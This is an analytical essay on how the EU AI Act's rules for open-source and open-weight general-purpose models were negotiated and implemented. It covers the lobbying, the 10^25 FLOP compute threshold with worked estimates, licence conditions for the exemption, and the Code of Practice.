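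One provision, Recital 60f, was easier on open developers. It called for a company offering a model through an API to keep helping its customers comply for as long as the service ran. The company could avoid this by handing over the model with extensive information about the data and development process, which a well-documented open release does anyway.

### The open-source groups object

In Open Future's *AI Act open source exemption* (2023), a letter of 14 April, Open Future, Creative Commons, Wikimedia, OpenForum Europe, EleutherAI, LAION, Hugging Face and GitHub had already asked the Parliament's lead negotiators to delete the sentence that excluded foundation models from the exemption. They accepted that commercial and high-risk systems should face requirements even if they were open-source. They objected to the exclusion because EleutherAI did not deploy its models, but published them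 so that scientists and auditors could study them.

GitHub's business depends on shared code, much as Hugging Face's depends on open models. In *How to get AI regulation right for open source*, GitHub says it has taken part in the EU deliberations since 2021 and sent its chief executive to Brussels to argue for an exemption for developers.

LAION, a German non-profit that publishes large datasets of images and text, sent a separate appeal two weeks later, titled *An Open Letter to the European Parliament*. It had the support of the European research network ELLIS, a German industry association with more than 400 member companies, and Robin Rombach, one of the developers of Stable Diffusion. The letter argued that openness makes AI safer because researchers and authorities can audit a model, find risks and develop countermeasures. It also warned that Europe would come to depend on a few foreign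 companies if the law discouraged open research.

LAION objected in particular to rules that treated every foundation model as high-risk. Recital 60g of the Parliament's final text stated that the new duties did not make foundation models high-risk systems. This answered the legal objection, but the practical burden on a volunteer group could still be heavy. LAION also proposed public supercomputers and suggested testing the highest-risk systems there in a closed environment with strong security. This is hard to reconcile with relying on public scrutiny after release, at least for those systems.

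After the vote, European businesses added a broader complaint. Their *Open letter to the representatives of the European Commission* objected that the Parliament would heavily regulate foundation models regardless of their use. This was the old argument for regulating only applications, and it was not specific to open source.

The joint policy paper of July was more constructive. It made five requests for the coming trilogues:

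1. Define "AI component", a term the Parliament had used without defining it.
2. Make clear that collaborative development and publication in public repositories do not bring open-source developers under the Act.
3. Keep the proposed AI Office, and have it work with open-source developers.
4. Let researchers do limited testing under real conditions, including through public demonstrations, without losing the research exemption.
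5. Scale the duties for foundation models to their use and impact.

For the fifth request, the groups proposed basic duties on risk assessment, data governance, documentation and transparency. The rest of Article 28b would apply only to models in commercial use or above some threshold. The Commission suggested a similar two-tier system in the October trilogue, which Open Future noted with approval.

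The second and fifth requests did not fit together as well as the paper suggested. The basic duties were to apply to models placed on the market or put into service, and under the second request, uploading a model to a public repository would count as neither. A group that published a very capable model free of charge could therefore have escaped even the duties that the signatories called justified. This may not have worried people who had Pythia in mind, but the proposal was not limited to small or harmless models.

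### The case for duties during development

The AI Now Institute and several allied researchers started from the opposite position in April 2023. In *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"* (Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues, 2023), they called for regulators to be involved throughout a model's life, beginning with data collection and design. Like the Future of Life Institute in 2022, they worried that products inherit a model's flaws, which they thought only the model's developer could properly correct. They therefore wanted developers to examine models before releasing them. More than 50 people and organizations signed, according to the AI Now Institute.

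Like Mozilla, they opposed the Council's exemption for providers that excluded high-risk uses in their instructions. They compared such disclaimers to privacy notices, which rarely tell people much about what happens to their data.

The brief does not discuss open source separately, and part of its reasoning applies mainly to closed models. It says that companies using a model usually cannot inspect its training data or find gaps in its testing. Companies using EleutherAI's models could, because EleutherAI had published the data and the training code. The brief's claim does hold for a model released as weights alone.

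The two camps also overlapped. Irene Solaiman, policy director at Hugging Face, signed the brief the same month her company signed the letter that Open Future sent to the Parliament. Open Future wrote in *Concerns Over the Impact of the AI Act on Open-Source R&D* (2023) that the risks of foundation models "must be tackled during the research and development phase". It wanted the standards to reflect how open projects work, but did not claim that openness made standards unnecessary.

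ALLAI, a Dutch organization, criticized the exemption for the smaller components, which the open-source groups had welcomed. Muller and Rebrean objected in *AIA Trilogue Topics* that open-source AI had no settled definition. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, had only begun work on one for AI in June 2023. Without a definition, companies could claim the exemption for products that were open in name only.

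Muller and Rebrean also pointed out that inherited flaws can start in a dataset. Someone might publish an unrepresentative dataset under the exemption, and a company might then use it to build a high-risk system that discriminates. They added an economic argument that the Parliament had missed: if publishers need not document their components, companies building high-risk products may avoid using them, and the exemption will do less for open source than its supporters hope. The argument is plausible, but the effect depends on how many developers follow Recital 12c's advice to write the documentation anyway.

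In their view, any exemption should come with a strict definition, a review of which duties open developers could reasonably meet, and a way to intervene if a component became too dangerous to remain exempt. Such an intervention would come too late for any weights that people had already downloaded.

### Scrutiny before and after release

The open-source groups' best evidence for their claim about scrutiny was Lensa, an app that turned users' photographs into stylized portraits and produced sexualized images of women. Lensa used Stable Diffusion, a model trained on LAION-5B, a public dataset of images and captions. A journalist searched the dataset and found images that encouraged this behaviour. With a closed model, she could have documented the portraits but not traced their source.

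The discovery depended on open data and could not have been made from the weights alone. The July paper acknowledged that access to source code is usually enough to understand ordinary software, but that understanding an AI system requires knowing how it was trained. LAION's argument is therefore considerably stronger for a project like Pythia than for the many models whose developers publish the weights but not the data.

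In September 2023, LAION's *Towards a Transparent AI Future* went further, calling open source the gold standard for AI security because a worldwide community can find flaws and fix them promptly, as with Linux. The claim about finding flaws is better supported than the claim about fixing them. Linux developers can repair a fault by publishing a small correction for users to install, but a bias learned from billions of images has no single faulty line, and correcting it may mean retraining the model.

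The claim that scrutiny after release comes too late can also be partly checked against the LLaMA leak. The leak supported the point that released weights cannot be recalled, but it did not show that the copies caused serious harm or that testing beforehand would have prevented any. Article 28b would not have stopped someone from leaking the file either, except perhaps through its cybersecurity requirement.

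The Parliament's approach also depended on pre-release tests being able to find the problems, and in 2023 even its supporters were cautious about this. According to Recital 60h, methods for outside audits were "still under development", and Gebru and colleagues wrote that no stable standard existed for evaluating the full range of risks. They warned that fixed benchmarks could turn evaluation into box-ticking. Developers could have been required to look for particular known problems, but the science was not advanced enough to require them to prove a model safe.

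The Lensa case involved a problem of the second kind. The journalist's search did not require Stable Diffusion to be public, and its developers could have searched the same dataset before training the model. Article 28b would have required them to examine their data for bias at that stage, a duty that EleutherAI and its partners were willing to accept.

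## The December 2023 compromise: a compute threshold and a partial exemption

The Parliament wanted binding duties for every foundation model, while the Council wanted the Commission to write the details later. In the trilogue of 2 and 3 October 2023, the Commission suggested a compromise with two tiers. According to Open Future's *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (2023), which relays a report from the French news service Contexte, developers of all foundation models would follow good practices such as documentation and testing. Models with a significant impact might also need outside audits. The Commission made the proposal only orally and had not decided which models would fall into the upper tier, though one source told Contexte that "size could be a criterion".

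Spain, which held the Council presidency, drew up a three-tier plan for the trilogue of 24 October. All foundation models would have transparency duties, "very capable" models would have more, and a third set of rules would apply to general-purpose systems with many users. Spain proposed to identify the very capable models by their training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single calculation such as a multiplication.

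Aleph Alpha, a German developer of language models, objected the same day in a joint statement with two other companies and a European AI network. The European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023) claims that training compute has no bearing on a model's risk and shows little about its capabilities except that the model may be large. That is too strong, since developers pay for more compute largely because it tends to produce better models. The statement also wrongly gives the unit as operations per second, which measures speed rather than the total amount of compute. But it correctly objects that legislators who write a fixed number into a law have to keep updating it.

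The signatories preferred to sort models by openness. Every developer would document its model and have its own staff red-team it (attack it to find weaknesses). A developer that also published the model, its risk documentation and a guide to responsible use would have no further duties. Closed models would face outside red-teaming before release and independent audits afterwards. This is backwards for the risk of deliberate misuse, because outside testers would examine only the models that a developer can still withdraw. Spain, by contrast, proposed abolishing the exemptions for open-source models, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models*.

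### France, Germany and Italy ask for self-regulation

On 9 November, in a technical committee of the Council, several governments opposed any rules for foundation models. The Parliament's representatives reportedly ended a meeting two hours early because they saw nothing left to discuss, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk*. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the member of Parliament Axel Voss, told the privacy professionals' association IAPP in *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure* that when he left the room he would have given the law "maybe 0% or 10% chance".

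About a week later, the three largest member states, Germany, France and Italy, set out their position in *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI rather than in the technology, and opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, but the only mandatory part was a model card for each model, listing details such as the number of parameters, the intended uses, and the results of bias studies and red-teaming.

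A European body could help write guidelines and check the cards, and companies could report developers that broke the code. There would be no penalties at first. If developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules and failed to correct the breaches, legislators could set up sanctions after an observation period and an impact assessment, which would have taken years. The paper never mentions open-source models. Its main requirement would have suited careful publishers such as EleutherAI, which supported documentation anyway, and a company releasing a far more capable model would have had to do little more to meet it.

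The governments also rejected the two-tier approach. Their reason, according to Euronews' *EU AI Act* (2023), a Reuters report, was that lighter rules for small European providers might make customers trust them less. This is a strange argument from governments that wanted to help those providers, since a two-tier law would have spared most of them the heavier duties. It makes more sense as a defence of the companies' ambitions, because under self-regulation a European developer could grow as large as OpenAI without ever facing the binding rules of an upper tier.

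Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, said Europe had to regulate applications, not technology, "if we want to play in the top AI league worldwide". The three countries hold almost half of the EU's population, so with one more government they could have blocked the law in the Council. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) expected statutory rules for foundation models to fall short of a qualified majority there. The Parliament rejected the three governments' paper. Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* reported that a technical meeting on 27 November made no progress. Meyer (2023) wrote the same day in *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* that the three governments had thrown the talks into disarray.

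### Mistral's argument and its interest

The French company Mistral AI, founded in April 2023, published its first model, Mistral 7B, that autumn. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told a conference in early October that the model was a tool, "almost as a programming language", and that developers should make their applications safe (Sifted, *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe*, 2023). In a statement of 16 November, which Willison (2023) reproduced, Mensch compared foundation models to the programming language C, arguing that legislators ban malware but do not regulate the language used to write it.

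The comparison works for liability, since it would be unfair to blame a toolmaker for every program its users write. It works less well for safety, because someone who wants to write malware in C has to know how, whereas a language model can supply part of the knowledge. Developers can also test before release whether a model does this. The Centre for Future Generations' *Europe's imperative to shape a safe AI future* objected instead that a law covering only applications would fall mainly on smaller businesses, while the few large companies that build the models regulated themselves.

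Mistral had unusually good access to the French government. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, reports that the company had 22 employees and a lobbyist, Cédric O, who had been France's secretary of state for digital affairs. It says that France's transparency authority had barred him from lobbying former government colleagues or owning shares in technology companies, and that his Mistral shares had reportedly earned him €23 million. While in office in 2022, he had called for more regulation. The founder of another French startup, who dined with President Macron and Mistral representatives, wrote that he had said something one week and seen Macron act on it the next. Aleph Alpha met German ministers and state secretaries 12 times between June and November 2023.

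The campaigners conclude that the two startups' influence was decisive. The timing fits, and the three-country paper repeats the companies' main argument. But Mistral had led a push to take foundation models out of the law entirely, according to TechCrunch's *EU ‘final’ talks to fix AI rules to run into second day*, and the final deal still kept binding duties for them. Mensch nevertheless told *Le Monde* afterwards that the Act was "perfectly manageable for us".

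In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million. Green members of the Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft's lobbying. Corporate Europe Observatory notes that the large American companies had lobbied less towards the end of the talks. This may support that suspicion, but the companies would also have had good reason to lobby less if Mistral was already arguing for what they wanted, even without coordinating with it.

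### Who wanted binding duties

Businesses were divided over the three governments' position. Stanford CRFM (2023) noted on 1 December that the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small and medium-sized companies, supported requirements for foundation models. Many such companies build on other people's models. DigitalEurope, an association whose members include foundation model developers, opposed the tiers. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said that exempting foundation models went against "the spirit of doing the AI Act in the first place". The Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now, Open Future and the Future of Life Institute all wanted binding requirements, although they had disagreed about open source.

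Stanford CRFM, a university research centre on foundation models, challenged developers who complained about costs to name the expensive items. It judged that most of its own proposed disclosures would have minimal cost, because developers already keep the information for business reasons, and that describing data sources and risks would cost somewhat more. The estimate leaves out the cost of lawyers, which weakens it especially for volunteer groups. CRFM also proposed a solution to EleutherAI's problem with energy figures. A developer that could not get the figures from its cloud provider could instead disclose who ran the hardware and where, so that others could estimate the energy used.

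For the upper tier, the researchers wanted to measure a model's demonstrated effect on society. They suggested counting paying customers, applications built on the model, or users across all those applications. Publishers of open models can't easily count their users, so companies would declare which models they relied on, much as scientific papers cite earlier work. This could work for companies selling to hospitals or banks. But all these counts would be available only after release, too late to affect the decision to publish the weights.

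RCG's *AI Act Trilogue*, a position paper from a group concerned with global catastrophic risks, proposed a threshold that developers could apply earlier. It called for stringent requirements for "frontier models", which legislators would initially define by training compute, with no exemption for those released under open-source licences. The final deal was closer to this proposal than to Stanford's.

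### The deal

On 28 November the Spanish presidency sent governments a new draft, printed in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). It used the term general-purpose AI model and put a model in the upper tier if it had "high-impact capabilities" or a significant reach in the EU market. A model would be presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^26 FLOP, and significant reach if it had at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A provider could try to show that its model was an exception and posed no systemic risk. The presidency also asked whether governments could accept an exemption for open-source models without systemic risk, although Spain had proposed abolishing the exemptions only weeks earlier.

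The last trilogue began on 6 December. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) quotes Euractiv's report of a provisional agreement on models the next day. Negotiators had cut the compute threshold to 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the Spanish figure. A model's number of business users no longer put it in the upper tier automatically, but became one of the criteria the new AI Office could use to place it there. Negotiators reached a deal on the whole law during the night of 8 December.

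Corporate Europe Observatory considers the threshold a victory for industry because it covered only GPT-4 at the time. In *What's Missing from the EU AI Act* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), the legal scholar Philipp Hacker wrote that it covered GPT-4 and perhaps Gemini and one or two others. By either count, few models had to meet the heavier duties. But the threshold was changed against the industry's wishes in the final week, and a threshold of 10^26 would have covered even fewer models.

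*A Frankenstein-like approach* (2023), by Paul Keller of Open Future, gives the wording of the exemption. A model qualified if its developer released it under a free and open-source licence and published its weights and information on its architecture and use. A model with open weights would therefore probably not have qualified if its licence banned certain uses, as Llama's did. The table shows the resulting duties.

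| Duty | Closed model below the threshold | Open-source model below the threshold | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies building on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Policy for respecting EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation, adversarial testing, reduction of systemic risks, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

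Coulter, Mukherjee and Foo reported for Reuters that a source close to the talks thought the exemption could count as a victory for Mistral and Aleph Alpha. TechCrunch's source was less sure and thought a developer might lose the exemption by putting its model on the market. The wording Keller quotes for models has no such condition, but the disagreement shows that the text was still unsettled.

For a very large open model, some of the duties in the last row are more useful than others. The law could do the most good by requiring evaluation and adversarial testing, which the developer can carry out before publishing the model. Cybersecurity protects the weights from theft only until the developer publishes them. Incident reporting continues after release, when the developer can see little of what happens. The agreed duties did not include a test of tamper resistance, so whether a safeguard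 had to survive fine-tuning depended on how regulators would interpret the duty to reduce systemic risks.

### How the threshold works

Anyone who knows a model's size and how much text it processed in training can estimate the compute:

*training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens*

The parameters are mainly the weights, and a token is a word or part of one. For each token, the model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The training program then works backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust the parameters. This takes about twice as many operations, or four, for a total of about six per parameter.

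The inputs in the table are the developers' published figures, except in the last row, which shows how many tokens a hypothetical model would need to reach the threshold.

| Model | Parameters in use | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Share of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 8% |
| DeepSeek-V3, the base of R1 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33% |
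| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 380% |
| Hypothetical mixture-of-experts model | 40 billion | 41.7 trillion | 1.0 × 10^25 | 100% |

A mixture-of-experts model divides much of its network into parts called experts and sends each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion are active for any one token, and only those count in the formula for training compute. A developer can therefore build a very large model and stay under the threshold. A model with as many active parameters as DeepSeek-V3 would cross it only after training on nearly three times as many tokens as Llama 3.1.

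By the same arithmetic, a model with 7 billion parameters would need about 238 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, more than a hundred times what Meta used for Llama 2. The compromise would therefore have spared Mistral 7B the heavier duties and, because of its open-source licence, some of the lighter ones.

The formula is a good approximation for ordinary pre-training, but it omits some of the computation that relates tokens to one another, and this omission matters more when the training texts are long. It also leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and learns from the ones that score well. Producing an answer takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and training on it takes another six.

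Suppose a model with 40 billion active parameters trains on 36 trillion tokens. The formula gives 8.64 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. If the model then generates 5 trillion tokens in reinforcement learning and trains on all of them, that adds 8 × 40 billion × 5 trillion, or 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The total is 1.02 × 10^25, just above the threshold, so a developer near the line can't count only pre-training compute. The compromise counted the "cumulative amount of compute used for its training" without saying whether that included compute used for failed runs or by a larger model to write training text. The Commission took up this question in later guidance.

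### Whether compute is the right measure

A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, because it has to reserve the machines, and it knows the total before release. Hardware records make the figure fairly hard to dispute, apart from the accounting questions above. Capability tests are closer to what legislators care about, but their results depend on which tests the developer runs and how hard it tries to draw out dangerous abilities. Customer numbers are available only after release, which is too late. For open weights, the best argument for using compute is that it is known before release, even though it is a crude measure.

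Critics from different camps objected to the threshold. Creative Commons' *On Openness & Copyright, EU AI Act Final Version Appears to Include Promising Changes* called it arbitrary and only loosely related to real-world impact. Hacker thought it far too high, arguing that models around 10^24 FLOP already posed safety and cybersecurity risks. Two days after the deal, Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model that matched or beat GPT-3.5 on many benchmarks despite its small size. Hacker took this as a sign that developers would get more capability out of less compute.

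DeepSeek's R1 supports his point about efficiency. It came close to the frontier in January 2025, although pre-training its base model took only about a third of the threshold by the estimate above. Reinforcement learning added to that, but it would have had to triple the total for R1 to reach the threshold. Llama 3.1 405B, released six months before R1, used more than ten times as much compute as R1's base model. Compute still separates small models from large ones of the same generation, but the models below a fixed threshold become more capable each year. CEPS (2026) estimates the gap between a frontier capability and its open-source equivalent at about six months, so a model below the threshold may not be far behind those above it.

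The deal partly allowed for this. The AI Office could designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, and regulators could change the threshold. Designation helps less with an open model than with a hosted one, because it may come after the weights have been released.

Hacker proposed much stricter rules. He wanted basic safety duties for all foundation models and cited a study that put compliance costs for models around 10^24 FLOP at roughly 1 per cent of development costs. Above a lower limit, such as 10^23 FLOP or the performance of GPT-3.5, he would have banned full open release until developers had learned how to build in lasting safeguards. Vetted researchers would have examined these models through hosted access. Llama 2 70B would have exceeded the compute limit eightfold. The ban addressed the irreversibility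 of open release, but it would have blocked most of the open models that researchers and small companies came to depend on, including R1, because of risks that nobody had yet measured.

### Open models that may disclose less

Keller objected to the exemption for the opposite reason. Open Future had helped write the July policy paper that asked for two tiers, and he thought the tiers alone gave open-source developers enough room. The exemption let developers release an open model with less documentation than a closed one. This gave companies that wanted to avoid even basic transparency a reason to choose an open licence while ignoring the spirit of openness, a practice known as open-washing.

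Suppose two companies train similar models below the threshold, and one sells access through an API while the other publishes the weights under an open-source licence. The first has to record how it trained and tested its model and tell its customers about the model's capabilities and limits. The second only has to publish information on the model's architecture and how to use it. Its users can run their own tests, but they can't work out from the weights what the developer tested, or what it found but didn't publish.

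Keller acknowledged that the gap was limited, because open models still needed a copyright policy and a summary of their training content. He argued that a well-run open project could easily provide the missing documentation, as the July paper had largely said. He proposed keeping the exemption for AI systems and dropping it for models. That seems right for companies with staff and money, but even easy paperwork can deter a student from uploading a small experimental model. Stanford CRFM had wanted to exempt students, hobbyists and non-commercial academic groups for that reason.

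Creative Commons, which had signed the same July paper, was more pleased and welcomed the exemption as "further breathing room" for open-source developers. It read the deal as confirming that people could share and collaborate on AI systems under open licences without falling under the Act, unless someone put a regulated system, such as a high-risk one, on the market or into service. It also preferred the new requirement for a summary of training content over the Parliament's version, which had asked specifically about copyrighted works. A developer might now only have to name the data collections it used, such as web pages from the Common Crawl archive. Creative Commons shared part of Keller's worry, noting that people still disagreed about what counted as an open-source licence for AI. It hoped the protection would go to models whose openness actually helped others hold them to account.

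### France's last objections

The ambassadors of the member states still had to approve the text. Bertuzzi (2024) reported in Euractiv that France tried to gather enough opposition to win changes or even reject the deal. Belgium, which had taken over the Council presidency in January, offered governments the text as it stood and kept to a tight schedule. Wissing found himself isolated in the German government and dropped his reservations. Italy held the presidency of the G7, where AI was an important topic, and chose not to obstruct the deal. The French government was divided. The economy ministry disliked the deal, but the culture ministry wanted to protect copyright holders and the interior ministry was content with the exceptions for law enforcement.

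Open Future's *Compromise text approved by the Member States* (2024) lists two remaining French objections to the rules on general-purpose models, that the summary of training content was too broad and that the compute threshold was too low. The summary would have mattered to any developer that regarded its choice of data as a trade secret, and the threshold to any that hoped to train a model on the scale of GPT-4.

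All 27 ambassadors approved the text on 2 February 2024. Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement* reports that France had obtained a regular update of the threshold and a mention of business secrecy in a recital. The update was a limited concession, because the Spanish draft of November had already let the Commission update the thresholds. When the Council formally adopted the Act in May, France repeated both concerns in a statement printed in the Council of the European Union's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), asking for a template that balanced confidentiality against the rights of copyright holders and for the classification of general-purpose models to keep up with the technology.

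The threshold stayed at 10^25 FLOP and is now in Article 51 of the Act. According to Bertuzzi (2025), Mensch still considered the law premature and too focused on technology in March 2025, but he called it workable and thought fragmented markets were a bigger problem for Europe. Four months later, MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act* (2025) reported that his company had signed a letter asking the Commission to pause the Act for two years.

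## The AI Act in force: what providers of open-weight models must do

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties for providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Providers whose models were already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. Some well-known open-weight models, including DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama 3.1, are still in this grace period.

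Under the final text, a free upload can trigger duties, a point the Parliament's 2023 draft had left unclear. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a provider is whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market. This applies whether or not the provider charges for the model, and wherever it is established. Recital 97 counts a direct download as one way of placing a model on the market. A volunteer group or a Chinese company that posts weights for Europeans to download is therefore a provider, an outcome the open-source groups had tried to prevent in July 2023.

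Very small models fall outside the rules. In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on who has to comply. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, which summarizes the test in those guidelines, a model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP (a hundredth of the threshold for systemic risk) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The compute figure is only indicative, so a model that exceeds it but can only transcribe speech would still not count.

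### What an open-source licence exempts

Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences from the Act, unless they are high-risk, prohibited, or subject to the transparency rules for chatbots and generated content. A system is a model plus whatever makes it usable, such as a chat interface, so the exemption is of little use to a developer that publishes only weights.

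Article 53(2) keeps the December 2023 deal's narrower exemption for models and specifies that the licence must allow people to access, use, modify and distribute the model. A developer that qualifies does not have to write technical documentation for the authorities or prepare information for companies that build on the model. The technical documentation includes the model's intended tasks, acceptable-use policies, training and testing process, and evaluation results, according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*.

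Under Article 54(6), a developer outside the EU also does not have to appoint a representative inside it. This saves a small project some money but leaves the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, without a contact in the EU who is legally responsible for answering its questions.

As in the December deal, every provider needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training content, and no model with systemic risk is exempt. Every provider must also cooperate with the authorities.

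### Which licences and business models qualify

The July 2025 guidelines explain what "free and open-source" means in the AI Act. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) notes that they are not binding, but that the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the draft with the final version, expects the guidelines to change further as the technology changes.

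A licence may require users to credit the developer and to pass the model on under the same or comparable terms. It loses the exemption if it:

- allows only research or non-commercial use;
- forbids users to redistribute the model;
- restricts companies above a certain number of users;
- requires a separate commercial licence for particular uses.

The guidelines seem to leave some room for narrow, proportionate terms against uses that would endanger public safety or fundamental rights. That would be sensible, because otherwise a developer would have to choose between the exemption and a clause against, say, weapons development. A developer with a long acceptable-use policy like Meta's, however, would be unwise to assume that it qualifies for the exemption.

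To keep the exemption, the developer also can't make money from the model in certain ways. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* describes the condition as no monetisation. Recital 103 mentions charging a price, selling support or other services, and using personal data for most purposes other than improving the software's security or compatibility. The Commission's guidelines are less strict than the Parliament's 2023 recital on paid support suggested. A developer loses the exemption if it gives the model free to academics but charges businesses, offers it only through its own paid platform, or makes users buy support without which the model won't work. It can still sell optional support, and it can apparently also publish the weights and charge customers for running the model for them, which is how several open-weight developers earn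 their income.

These tests are good at identifying developers that call a product open when it isn't. They are almost no help in judging how dangerous a model is, because a licence that excludes a few very large companies leaves the model just as useful to a criminal.

### When a user becomes a provider

People who download a model often modify it. Under the Commission's guidelines, they become the provider of the modified model if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier can't find out that figure, they use a third of the relevant compute threshold instead.

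Very few people will reach that point. Suppose a developer trained a model on 4 trillion tokens, and a company fine-tunes all of the model's weights on 100 million tokens of its own documents. Compute per token is about the same in both cases, so the company has used one 40,000th of the original compute. It would need to train on about 1.3 trillion tokens to become a provider. Its duties would then cover only the modification, at least for a model without systemic risk.

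The rule spares thousands of small businesses from paperwork about models they barely changed. It also spares people who remove safeguards, because fine-tuning a model to stop refusing takes far less than a third of the compute used to train it. The guidelines list a change in systemic risk as a reason to treat someone as a provider, so the Commission could argue that compute is the wrong test here. But someone who anonymously publishes a model without its safeguards is unlikely to respond to the Commission, so in practice the law has to rely on the original developer to anticipate what others will do to its model.

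### How a model is classed as a systemic risk

Article 51 keeps the two routes into the upper tier from the December 2023 deal. A model above 10^25 FLOP is presumed to belong there, and the Commission can also add a model by deciding that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Recital 111 resolves one of the questions the deal left open about how to count compute. The total includes compute used to generate synthetic training data and to fine-tune the model before release.

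A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that the model is an exception, but the Commission can reject the argument. Under Article 52, the Commission can also designate models below the threshold, and a scientific panel of 60 experts can alert it to such models. A provider can ask for a new assessment six months after its model is designated.

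Annex XIII lists what the Commission should consider:

- the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, and the compute;
- the kinds of input and output the model handles;
- results on benchmarks, including how autonomous and adaptable the model is and which tools it can use;
- its reach, which the law presumes to be high once 10,000 registered businesses in the EU have access;
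- the number of registered end users.

The last two items suit a hosted service. People can copy an open-weight model without registering, so a very popular one might have no registered users. The Commission would have to rely on capability tests, which it can at least run on a published model without asking for access.

Recital 110 comes closest to treating open weights as a special case. It lists a model's release and distribution strategy, and the potential to remove its guardrails, among the factors that influence systemic risk. Two equally capable models can therefore pose different risks if one is available only through an API and the other can be downloaded. But Annex XIII includes neither factor, so they bear more clearly on how a provider must assess its model than on whether the model is in the upper tier.

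### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with adversarial testing, mitigate risks, report incidents, and secure both the model and its physical infrastructure. The article doesn't mention open weights. The Commission relied on a voluntary Code of Practice, finished by independent experts on 10 July 2025, to fill in the details. Providers can show that they comply by using the Code or another adequate method.

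The Code's chapter on safety and security covers four main dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A signatory sets out in advance what level of risk it will accept, tests the model, and proceeds only if the risk stays within that level. It sends the AI Office a report on the model by the time of release.

The chapter also addresses a gap in the 2023 compromise, which did not say whether safeguards had to survive fine-tuning. Under the Code, safeguards must be robust enough to withstand attacks such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning, given how the provider plans to release the model. Refusals that a user can remove with an afternoon of fine-tuning may be adequate for a model behind an API that doesn't offer fine-tuning, but they would be hard to defend as the main protection for a model that anyone can download.

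The Code sets no minimum standard for tamper resistance, and if Casper and colleagues are right about fine-tuning, a provider can promise only to delay tampering. The provider can still filter the training data or release the model in stages, both of which the Code lists as possible measures. One of its examples of staged access is to withhold the weights at first. The Code leaves it to the provider to decide whether a dangerous model should ever become downloadable.

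Signatories must protect a model's weights from theft only until they publish or delete them. They also do not have to protect a model that is less capable than one already available for download. This exemption makes sense because a thief gains little from stealing a model that is worse than a free one, but it means that each strong open release lowers the security required of weaker closed models.

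The Code's deadlines for reporting incidents range from two days, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, to 15 days, for some other harms. Each period starts when the provider learns that its model was involved. A company running a model on its own servers may learn this from its logs, whereas the publisher of a downloaded model has to hear it from users, researchers or the police.

### Who signed, and why Meta refused

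The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). xAI accepted only the safety chapter. Mistral signed weeks after joining the call to delay the Act.

Meta, then the largest American publisher of open weights, declined to sign the Code of Practice on the day the Commission's guidelines appeared (PPC Land, *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*). Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. He also feared that it would hold back European companies building on AI models. His public statement did not single out open weights.

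Kaplan had a point about outside testing. Article 55 requires evaluation but does not specify by whom, and Recital 114 allows internal or independent testing, as appropriate. The Code goes further and generally calls for signatories to bring in independent evaluators. Yet in November 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told journalists that the Act itself requires external testing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

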